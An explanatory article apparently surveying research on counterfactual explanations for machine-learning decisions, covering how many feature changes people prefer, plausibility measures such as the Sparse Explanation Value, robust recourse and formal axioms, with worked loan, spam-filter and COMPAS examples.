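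Participants chose the explanation with the smaller unweighted change in about 64% of cases, and the one with fewer changed features in about 69%. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that neither measure captures preferences well enough. Still, random choices would have matched each measure about half the time, so these participants leaned towards fewer changes. The pilot can't show whether they cared about the number of changes itself, because an explanation with fewer changes often has a smaller total change as well.

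The researchers' own weights did worst, at about 36%, and the participants' comments suggest why. One person preferred moving from a private employer to a government job over asking for a smaller loan. Two others ranked the features from easiest to hardest as follows:

- Participant 7: loan amount, credit score, income, employment, education
- Participant 20: loan amount, income, education, employment, credit score

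Both found the loan amount easiest to change, but credit score came second for one and last for the other. A personal measure of difficulty therefore needs a separate weight $w_i$ for each feature and each person:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\text{range of feature } i}$$

This can reverse a choice. Suppose the weights follow the two rankings, from 1 for the easiest feature to 5 for the hardest. Explanation A raises the credit score by 15% of its range. Explanation B raises income by 10% of its range and lowers the loan amount by 10%.

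| | A: one change | B: two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 7 | 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 | 3 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.40 |
| Participant 20 | 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 | 2 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.30 |

Participant 7 would choose the single change and participant 20 would choose the pair, but a search that minimises the number of changes would give both of them the single change.

Choudhury and colleagues learn the weights from each person's choices between pairs of explanations. They fit a Bradley-Terry model to these choices to estimate how strongly the person favours changing one feature over another.

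The pilot also suggested that people have limits on how large a change they find plausible. Participants sometimes chose an explanation only because the alternative required an implausibly large change. If participant 7 considered any rise in credit score above 10% of the range impossible, explanation A would be useless to that person despite its low total.

A two-day study with 41 participants (the main text gives 43) led to the Acceptability and Weighted Proximity model. It combines personal limits on how far each feature may move with personal difficulty weights, and does not consider how many features change. The model predicted the preferred explanation with 84.37% accuracy, which Choudhury and colleagues describe as a 34% improvement over measures such as unweighted distance.

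The result supports asking people what they find difficult, at least for loans with five features. It can't be compared directly with the 69% for fewer changes in the pilot, because the pilot used different participants and specially selected pairs. Participants in both studies judged imaginary applications, so they did not have to earn the extra income or find the new job.

Other research suggests that simplicity is only one of several things readers want. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), which compared loan decisions with targeted advertising, found that people could tolerate moderate complexity. They generally liked counterfactual explanations less than other kinds, though this aversion was weaker after a negative decision such as a refused loan. Participants in the eye-tracking experiment in *AI Explainability* did not necessarily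 prefer simple explanations, and their preferences depended strongly on personal characteristics, including their experience with AI systems.

Replacing explanation size with a larger set of automatic measures may not help. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared widely used measures with people's ratings of the same explanations. Combining more measures did not improve predictions of the ratings and often made the predictions worse.

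### Liking an explanation and learning from it

These studies all concern what people prefer. An explanation may also need to help someone predict what the model will do in another case, and people cannot always tell whether it has helped.

Warren and colleagues measured both in an experiment with 127 people. A simulated app predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving from units drunk, body weight, drinking time, sex and whether the person had a full stomach. Participants first predicted the app's answer in 40 cases and received feedback after each. They then predicted 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

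During the first phase, one group saw counterfactual explanations (for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4). A second group saw causal explanations (for example, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units). The control group saw only the outcome.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.83 | 26.15 |
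| Causal | 61.4% | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.86 | 23.12 |

Counterfactual explanations raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points over the control group, or fewer than four extra correct answers out of 80. Their advantage over causal explanations was smaller and not statistically significant. Yet people were much more satisfied with the counterfactual explanations and trusted them more. Judging the two kinds by satisfaction alone would have exaggerated the difference in how well people could predict the app.

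Every counterfactual explanation in this experiment changed exactly one feature, so the experiment provides no evidence about explanation length. It does show that people can learn about some features better than others, even when all the explanations have size 1. Whichever explanation people had seen, their accuracy improved from the first phase to the second for sex and stomach fullness, which have two possible values each, but not for units, weight or drinking time. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of values may matter more than whether a feature is a category or a quantity, since accuracy tended to be lower for features with more values.

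The evidence on how complexity affects accuracy is indirect and mixed. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers made a system's rules increasingly complex. People took longer and found the task harder, but their accuracy hardly changed. Other researchers have found that people were less accurate and less confident with larger explanations of other kinds. But a set of general rules differs from a list of changes to one input, and none of the experiments described here varied the length of counterfactual explanations and measured how well people predicted the model.

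In such an experiment, the choice of questions could determine which explanation length appears to work better. For the spam message, both {free, prize} and {winner, click, free} are irreducible explanations of the same decision, so the researchers could show each to a different group. Suppose they then asked whether deleting "winner", "click" and "prize" would remove the spam label. It would, but readers of the shorter explanation might well answer no, because they have no reason to think that "winner" or "click" matters. If the question were about deleting "free" and "prize", those readers would already know the answer and the other group would have to guess. A fair test would therefore ask about many different altered messages.

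Greater reliance on an explanation is not evidence of understanding either. In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (2025), participants relied significantly more on suggestions from a method that takes user feedback than on those from DiCE. This helps only if the suggestions are good. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues summarise, people who saw one type of explanation reported understanding the system better, but they predicted its decisions no more accurately than the control group and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

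### The sizes that methods return

In *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026) explained predictions that a US flight would arrive more than 15 minutes late. Their model used 13 features, such as departure delay, distance and the popularity of each airport. They compared DiCE with their own variant, DiCE<sub>f</sub>, on two versions of the model. The median number of changed features ranged from 3 to 5.

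These medians lie between the 3 and 6 changes that the students saw for houses, which also had 13 features. This doesn't show that they suit passengers, because flights are a different subject and Bensalem and colleagues had not yet reported any tests with users. They also asked for five different explanations per flight, so a passenger who received all of them could have about 25 changes to read.

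Some of those changes might not register with the passenger at all. Bensalem and colleagues let the reader define a vocabulary for each feature, such as "low", "medium" and "high", with gradual transitions between the words. A change is *perceptible* if it alters the reader's description of the value. For instance, if someone calls both 600 and 700 miles a medium distance, moving from one to the other is not perceptible. The share of perceptible changes in an explanation is

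$$\frac{\text{changed features whose description also changes}}{\text{all changed features}}$$

An explanation with five changed features, of which only two get a new description, therefore scores 0.4.

| Model and method | Median changed features | Explanations with only perceptible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, DiCE | 5 | 30.8% |
| Ordinary data, DiCE<sub>f</sub> | 5 | 100% |
| Data rewritten with the vocabulary, DiCE | 3 | 49.5% |
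| Data rewritten with the vocabulary, DiCE<sub>f</sub> | 5 | 100% |

DiCE and DiCE<sub>f</sub> both have a 5 for ordinary data, but their explanations are rather different. More than two-thirds of DiCE's explanations contained at least one change that the reader's own words would not capture, while all of DiCE<sub>f</sub>'s changes were perceptible. The paper counts every change to a category, such as the airline, as perceptible, which may be too generous for readers who don't know the airlines.

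Leaving out imperceptible changes would shorten the explanation, but the remaining changes might not alter the prediction. Bensalem and colleagues warn that partly perceptible explanations can mislead because the reader can't see a necessary change. It is better to prune unnecessary changes first, then give exact figures for any imperceptible change that remains.

Some methods return explanations longer than any tested in these user studies. Growing Spheres changed 14 features on average for the census model described earlier, and the linear classifier for web pages needed about 15 words. Fifteen words may be easier to take in than 15 changes to a loan application, especially when several of the words belong to one topic. Keane and colleagues likewise expect the best length to differ between tables, texts and images, partly because people group related details into larger units.

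### Setting a length limit

The number of changes people can use varies from reader to reader, and most of the suggestions below go beyond what anyone has tested. They are starting points for trying out explanations with the people who will use them.

| Reader and task | Starting point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant who wants a different decision | No fixed limit. Exclude changes that the person can't make, then prefer those the person finds easiest. | Choices about imaginary loans in the study by Choudhury and colleagues |
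| Customer who wants to know the reason | Up to three changes, or more if the short version seems unrealistic. | Conflicting summaries of one group's research, and ratings by 46 students |
| Specialist who checks the model | All changes in a pruned explanation, with related ones grouped. | Judgement, apart from an anecdotal limit of five tokens for code |
| Anyone who needs to predict the model | No recommended number. Compare several lengths. | No experiment here varied length and measured prediction |

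The two published ranges, two to three changes and three to four, overlap only at three. Three is therefore a convenient default, but the overlap doesn't show that three changes work better than two or five. Keane and colleagues also favour a low number, mainly because it sets a demanding standard for comparing methods.

A limit on the number of changes should affect which explanations the software shows first, but the software shouldn't drop changes from an explanation to meet it. If an irreducible explanation has six changes and the software shows only the three most important, an applicant who makes those three will still be refused. If no valid explanation fits the limit, the software can show all six changes in groups, or tell the applicant that it found no shorter explanation.

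Stopping the search at three changes would leave some decisions without an explanation. A better approach is to let the search continue and record how often it returns more than three changes. If it does so for a third of refused applicants, a design that works only for short explanations is unsuitable for that model.

A developer can test a limit by choosing decisions that have realistic explanations of different lengths, assigning the lengths to readers at random, and asking the readers to predict the model's output for new inputs. The developer can also collect ratings, but they shouldn't replace the predictions. Warren and colleagues calculated that they needed 126 participants for a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect with three groups. The effect of showing four changes instead of three is probably smaller, so a test with 20 colleagues could expose confusing wording but could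 not establish the best length.

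## When the smallest change is a poor explanation

An explanation with a single change fits any length limit, but it can still be useless. *Improving Decision Sparsity* gives the example of a 21-year-old with three years of credit history who is refused a loan and told that 15 years of history would have changed the decision. This explanation is valid and as small as possible, but the applicant would have had to start borrowing at age six.

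Minimising size does not prevent such results. It can also favour an input that barely crosses the decision boundary, or a single change that takes more effort than several others together.

### Changed inputs that resemble no real case

Searching for a counterfactual explanation is very similar to attacking the model, as Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*. An attacker making an *adversarial example* also looks for the smallest change to an input that alters its classification, but doesn't care whether the result makes sense to anyone. For example, a small change to a handwritten 9 can make a classifier label it 4 even though the result doesn't look like a normal 4, or could pass for either digit.

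Their method is a gradient-guided search, adapted from an algorithm others designed for adversarial attacks. It stops when several neural networks, on average, give the new class a high enough probability, or when it reaches a step limit. Networks trained separately tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs, so aiming for a high average probability steers the search towards inputs that resemble the training data and away from borderline cases.

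Tables of data can produce equally strange results. In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on COMPAS, a set of Florida criminal records, to predict who would reoffend within two years. DiCE's explanation for a 23-year-old man changed only his number of juvenile crimes. The model would have predicted that he was unlikely to reoffend if he had committed five instead of one. For a 19-year-old, DiCE raised the number of juvenile crimes from 3 to 7 and the number of juvenile misdemeanours from 2 to 11, so the altered record has more misdemeanours than crimes.

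### The Sparse Explanation Value

Sun and colleagues try to avoid such inputs by choosing the new values in advance. They take a *reference*, such as the average values of people who received the other prediction, and allow each feature to change only to its reference value. The minimum explanation size under this rule, called the *Sparse Explanation Value* (SEV), is the smallest number of features that must change to alter the prediction. For the 23-year-old it is 1, because lowering his prior crimes from 2 to 1 changes the prediction.

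In the paper, this count is called SEV⁻. A reverse version, SEV⁺, starts from the reference and counts how many of the person's own values are needed to produce the original prediction. In one example, an applicant rents a home, has a high-school education and wants to borrow more than $10,000. The reference has a mortgage, a bachelor's degree and a loan of $5,000 to $10,000. Giving the reference the larger loan makes it high-risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. But reducing the applicant's loan does not make them low-risk unless housing or education also changes, so SEV⁻ is 2.

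The search tests every set of features in order of size, so its count is exact unless it reaches a preset limit. On German credit data with 20 features, the average SEV⁻ for four types of model ranged from 1.29 to 1.74. Sun and colleagues could lower it further by adding a training penalty for cases that no single change would flip. On census data, this penalty reduced SEV⁻ to 1 for every case with a neural network and with an ensemble of trees, with almost no loss of accuracy. Developers can therefore influence explanation size by how they train the model as well as by which search method they choose.

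Values that are each typical can form an unusual combination, as in the example of the 21-year-old with 15 years of credit history. *Improving Decision Sparsity* therefore groups the people who received the other prediction into clusters and uses the centre of the nearest cluster as the reference. The table compares this version with the original and with two other methods, all applied to logistic regression models. Each cell gives the number of changed features and then the median log-likelihood of the changed input. A higher log-likelihood means that the input better resembles people with the other prediction. The values are comparable only within a row.

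| Data | Growing Spheres | DiCE | SEV⁻, one reference | SEV⁻, nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 / 52 | 2.76 / −53,909 | 1.51 / −124,914 | 1.17 / 50 |
| Hospital readmission | 33 / 320 | 2.76 / −74,297 | 1.63 / 310 | 1.28 / 321 |
| COMPAS | 7 / 10.5 | 3.20 / −6.7 | 1.22 / 14.7 | 1.19 / 14.4 |
| FICO credit | 23 / −10.9 | 3.27 / −20.1 | 2.76 / −20.1 | 2.21 / −19.3 |

On the German credit data, the version with one reference needed few changes but produced by far the least likely inputs. Using the nearest cluster made the inputs much more likely and the explanations shorter, so small size and plausibility do not always conflict. But on the FICO data, all three methods with short explanations produced less likely inputs than Growing Spheres.

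Growing Spheres has an advantage in this comparison because it changed every feature in all four data sets by only tiny amounts, and an input that hardly moves stays about as likely as it was. The comparison of size favours SEV because, as *Improving Decision Sparsity* acknowledges, the competing methods were not designed to change few features. The medians also don't show how poor some explanations are. For the cluster version on the German credit data, the median is 50 but the mean is −40,622, so some inputs must still be extremely unlikely.

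A low SEV can also result from a reference far from the applicant, because each feature can then change a lot and fewer features are needed to flip the prediction. Moving the reference for the FICO data closer to the decision boundary raised the average SEV⁻ from 2.76 to 4.95.

If the changed input is still implausible, the method can move more features to their reference values until the input is likely enough. This makes the explanation more plausible but adds changes that aren't needed to get the new prediction.

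### The images people make

In two user studies reported in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to explain a classifier's mistakes on handwritten digits and simple drawings by producing counterfactual images. The researchers then applied several automatic methods, including the one by Wachter and colleagues, to the same images. They compared the human and automatic counterfactuals by their distance from the original image, their resemblance to real data and their similarity to *prototypes*, or typical members of a class.

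People made meaningful edits, larger than the minimum, that brought the image closer to a prototype of the other class. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations based on prototypes to ones that lie just across the decision boundary.

This is good evidence that a minimal change in pixels is a poor model of how people explain images. It is weaker evidence about the number of changes in a table or text, where a single change can be meaningful. Making an image is also a different task from learning from one. Someone who turns an unclear 9 into a clear 4 shows what a 4 should look like, but not necessarily which part of the image misled the classifier. Both SEV papers cite this study in support of typical reference values, although both use tabular data and neither tested its explanations on people.

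### Just across the boundary

Removing the words in the smallest explanation, {free, prize}, lowers the spam message's score from 10 to 4. The filter labels a message spam at 5 or more, so the message becomes spam again if the sender adds a word worth 1 point. It also becomes spam again if an update to the filter raises the effect of "winner", which is still in the message, from 3 points to 4.

Suppose we require a margin of 2, so that the score has to be 3 or lower. No pair of words achieves this, and the minimum size rises from two words to three:

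| Words deleted | New score | Margin below 5 | Meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| free, prize | 4 | 1 | no |
| winner, click, free | 4.5 | 0.5 | no |
| winner, click, prize | 4.5 | 0.5 | no |
| click, free, prize | 2.5 | 2.5 | yes |
| winner, free, prize | 1 | 4 | yes |
| all four | −0.5 | 5.5 | yes |

The requirement also changes which explanations are irreducible. All three words in {winner, free, prize} are necessary under the requirement, but one is unnecessary without it. Longer explanations are not automatically safer, since {winner, click, free} has a smaller margin in the table than {free, prize}.

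A larger margin here requires deleting more words because each word can only be present or deleted. With continuous features, the search can sometimes move the same feature further. The loan applicant who needed an income of £45,000 could aim for £50,000, and the explanation would still have one change.

In practice, methods that guard against changes to the model often change more features instead. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*, studied *robust recourse*, which means advice that should still work after the lender updates its model. For an original input $x_0$ and a model with parameters $\theta_0$, they look for the input $x$ that solves

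$$\min_x \max_{\|\theta-\theta_0\|_p\leq\alpha} \ell(f_\theta(x),1) + \lambda\|x-x_0\|_1$$

The first term is large when the updated model is unlikely to give the desired decision, and the second is the total size of the changes. The inner maximum selects the worst update within a distance of $\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ makes the requirement stricter.

This can add features to an explanation. Suppose a refused applicant needs 6 more points and has neither savings nor a deposit. Each unit of savings adds 2 points, and each unit of deposit adds 1.5. The solution with the fewest units is 3 units of savings.

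Now suppose that an update could lower the points per unit by up to 1 in total. In the worst case, the whole reduction applies to whichever feature the applicant has more of. The applicant would then need 6 units of savings alone, or 2.4 units of each feature, for a total of 4.8. The robust solution with the smallest total change therefore changes two features, although changing savings alone would still be enough.

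Kyaw and colleagues tested their algorithm on the German credit data and on loans from the US Small Business Administration. When they raised $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5, all the algorithms changed more features, especially ROAR, an earlier gradient-based method. When they lowered $\lambda$, which reduces the penalty on large changes, ROAR changed every feature, while the optimal algorithms changed the same number as before on the business loans and one or two more on the German credit data. Some of the extra changes in robust explanations therefore come from the search method rather than the robustness requirement.

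For logistic regression on the German credit data, requiring robustness raised the total in the formula from 0.68 to 0.85 at one setting of $\lambda$. For a neural network on the same data, the total rose from 1.60 to 4.25 at another setting. In the tests with neural networks, no algorithm could guarantee the desired decision under the worst-case updates, however large the changes. None of these algorithms directly minimises the number of features, so the results do not show how far robustness raises the minimum size.

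### One hard change or several easy ones

Schut and colleagues describe a landlord whose house is unlikely to sell for $300,000. They argue that if repainting the kitchen would be enough, an explanation that also includes the bathroom is worse because it is less concise. This is clearly right when one explanation contains the other.

Choosing between explanations is harder when they contain different changes. Suppose that repainting one room wouldn't change the prediction, but either repainting two rooms or turning the garage into a bedroom would. A search for the fewest changes would choose the garage conversion, even though repainting two rooms is surely easier. Choudhury and colleagues found that people also differ in which changes they consider easy, so a fixed ranking of difficulty would not suit everyone.

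Adding up the effort for each feature can also give the wrong total. Kyaw and colleagues note that their measure of effort ignores dependencies between features. For example, a new job might change an applicant's income, employer and occupation all at once, so an explanation that lists three changes would require only one action.

### The case for small explanations

The strongest argument for small explanations is that they show what the model responds to, including its faults. Telling the 23-year-old that more juvenile crimes would have helped him is useless as advice, but it is correct, and an auditor would want to know that the model can predict lower risk when juvenile crimes are added. A search limited to typical values would report his prior crimes instead and could miss this fault.

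Excluding features that people can't change may also hide the reason for a prediction. Sun and colleagues tried this with age and sex in a linear model for the COMPAS data. For 34.4% of the people with an unfavourable prediction, resetting all the other features at once did not change the prediction. An explanation that leaves out age and sex can't account for these cases. Retraining the model reduced the share to 3.35% and accuracy from 68% to 65%. Sun and colleagues warn that restricting explanations may obscure a model's biases.

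Small explanations are also easier to verify, because they have far fewer subsets to test. A larger explanation may include irrelevant changes. Someone who reads that deleting "winner", "free" and "prize" removes the spam label cannot tell that deleting "winner" was unnecessary.

These are good reasons to start with the smallest explanation when testing a model. They are less convincing for an applicant who has to act on the explanation, because a fault in the model is a poor basis for a financial plan. The same system can serve both testers and applicants by running two searches that allow different changes.

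### Four ways to choose

A search that has another aim besides size needs a rule for combining the two. The table shows the results of four common rules for the spam message, with the margin below the threshold as the second aim.

| Rule | Words deleted | What the rule sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest size first, with margin as a tie-break | free, prize | Any amount of margin, if this saves one word |
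| Lowest value of size − 0.5 × margin | winner, free, prize | A clear reason for the choice, since the result depends on the weight |
| Largest margin with at most three words | winner, free, prize | Brevity within the limit, and any explanation that exceeds it |
| All options that no other option beats | {free, prize}, {winner, free, prize} and all four words | A single answer |

The size-first rule is the easiest to explain, and it always returns an explanation of minimum size. It uses the margin only to break ties between explanations of that size. The spam message has just one, so the margin doesn't affect the result.

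A **weighted sum** adds the aims together, as Wachter and colleagues do with validity and distance. One of the image methods that Delaney and colleagues tested combines five terms. The weights can determine the result. For the spam message, a weight on the margin below 1/3 selects two words, one between 1/3 and 2/3 selects three, and a higher one selects all four.

A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose the best three-word explanation had a margin of only 2.5. No other explanation would be as short and have as large a margin, but the rule would not select it at any weight, because it would choose two words below 4/9 and all four above.

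If the search is limited to three words, it uses all three because the third increases the margin, but if it is limited to one, it finds nothing. For an applicant, it often makes more sense to set a required margin instead of a size limit, exclude impossible changes, and then minimise the size. With a required margin of 2, {click, free, prize} and {winner, free, prize} tie for the smallest size, and the tie can be broken by choosing the second, which has the larger margin.

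An explanation is *non-dominated* if no other explanation is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. Showing all the non-dominated explanations reveals how much margin each extra word adds, here 3 points for the third word and another 1.5 for the fourth. But the list can become long when effort and plausibility are also separate aims. Kyaw and colleagues plot the same kind of trade-off between cost and validity, but to compare algorithms rather than to offer applicants a choice.

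### What the axioms settle

Formal theory does not identify one of these rules as correct. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, from February 2026, considers which combinations of desirable properties, or axioms, a method can satisfy. Three of the axioms describe most existing methods:

- *Success*: the method returns at least one explanation for every input.
- *Novelty*: an explanation contains only values that differ from those in the original input.
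- *Weak Validity*: putting these values into the input changes the decision.

The paper proves that a method satisfies all three axioms exactly when it ranks every valid set of new values above everything else and returns the highest-ranked sets. It then proves that irreducibility, the number of changes and distance each give such a ranking. All three approaches therefore satisfy the axioms, so the choice between them has to depend on something else, such as what the explanation is for.

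An explanation of the smallest size may stop working when the rest of the input changes. In the paper's example, a classifier that suggests where to take a friend recommends the cinema when the weather is freezing and the friend likes reading. Hot weather would change the answer to the beach, and a friend who likes skiing would change it to the mountains. Both explanations have size 1, but hot weather leads to the beach whatever the friend likes, while skiing leads to the mountains only if it is freezing. The paper proves that a method whose explanations may contain only new values cannot always provide one that works whatever the rest of the input is.

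The paper also examines how hard it is to check explanations when the model is a known logical formula. Confirming that an explanation is minimum-size is co-NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast in every case. The paper states that the time needed to check irreducibility grows only in proportion to the number of features. That claim is hard to reconcile with the lender's model from the section on pruning, where undoing any one of three changes brought back the refusal even though a higher income alone was enough to avoid it.

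The paper suggests that another form of explanation, the *necessary reason*, may suit people better. It gives the current values that keep the decision in place, without listing alternatives. For example, "If it had not been hot, the answer would not have been the beach" covers both mild and freezing weather. The argument is based on earlier research into people's preference for concise explanations, not on new user tests. Some decisions, including the cinema recommendation above, have no necessary reason.
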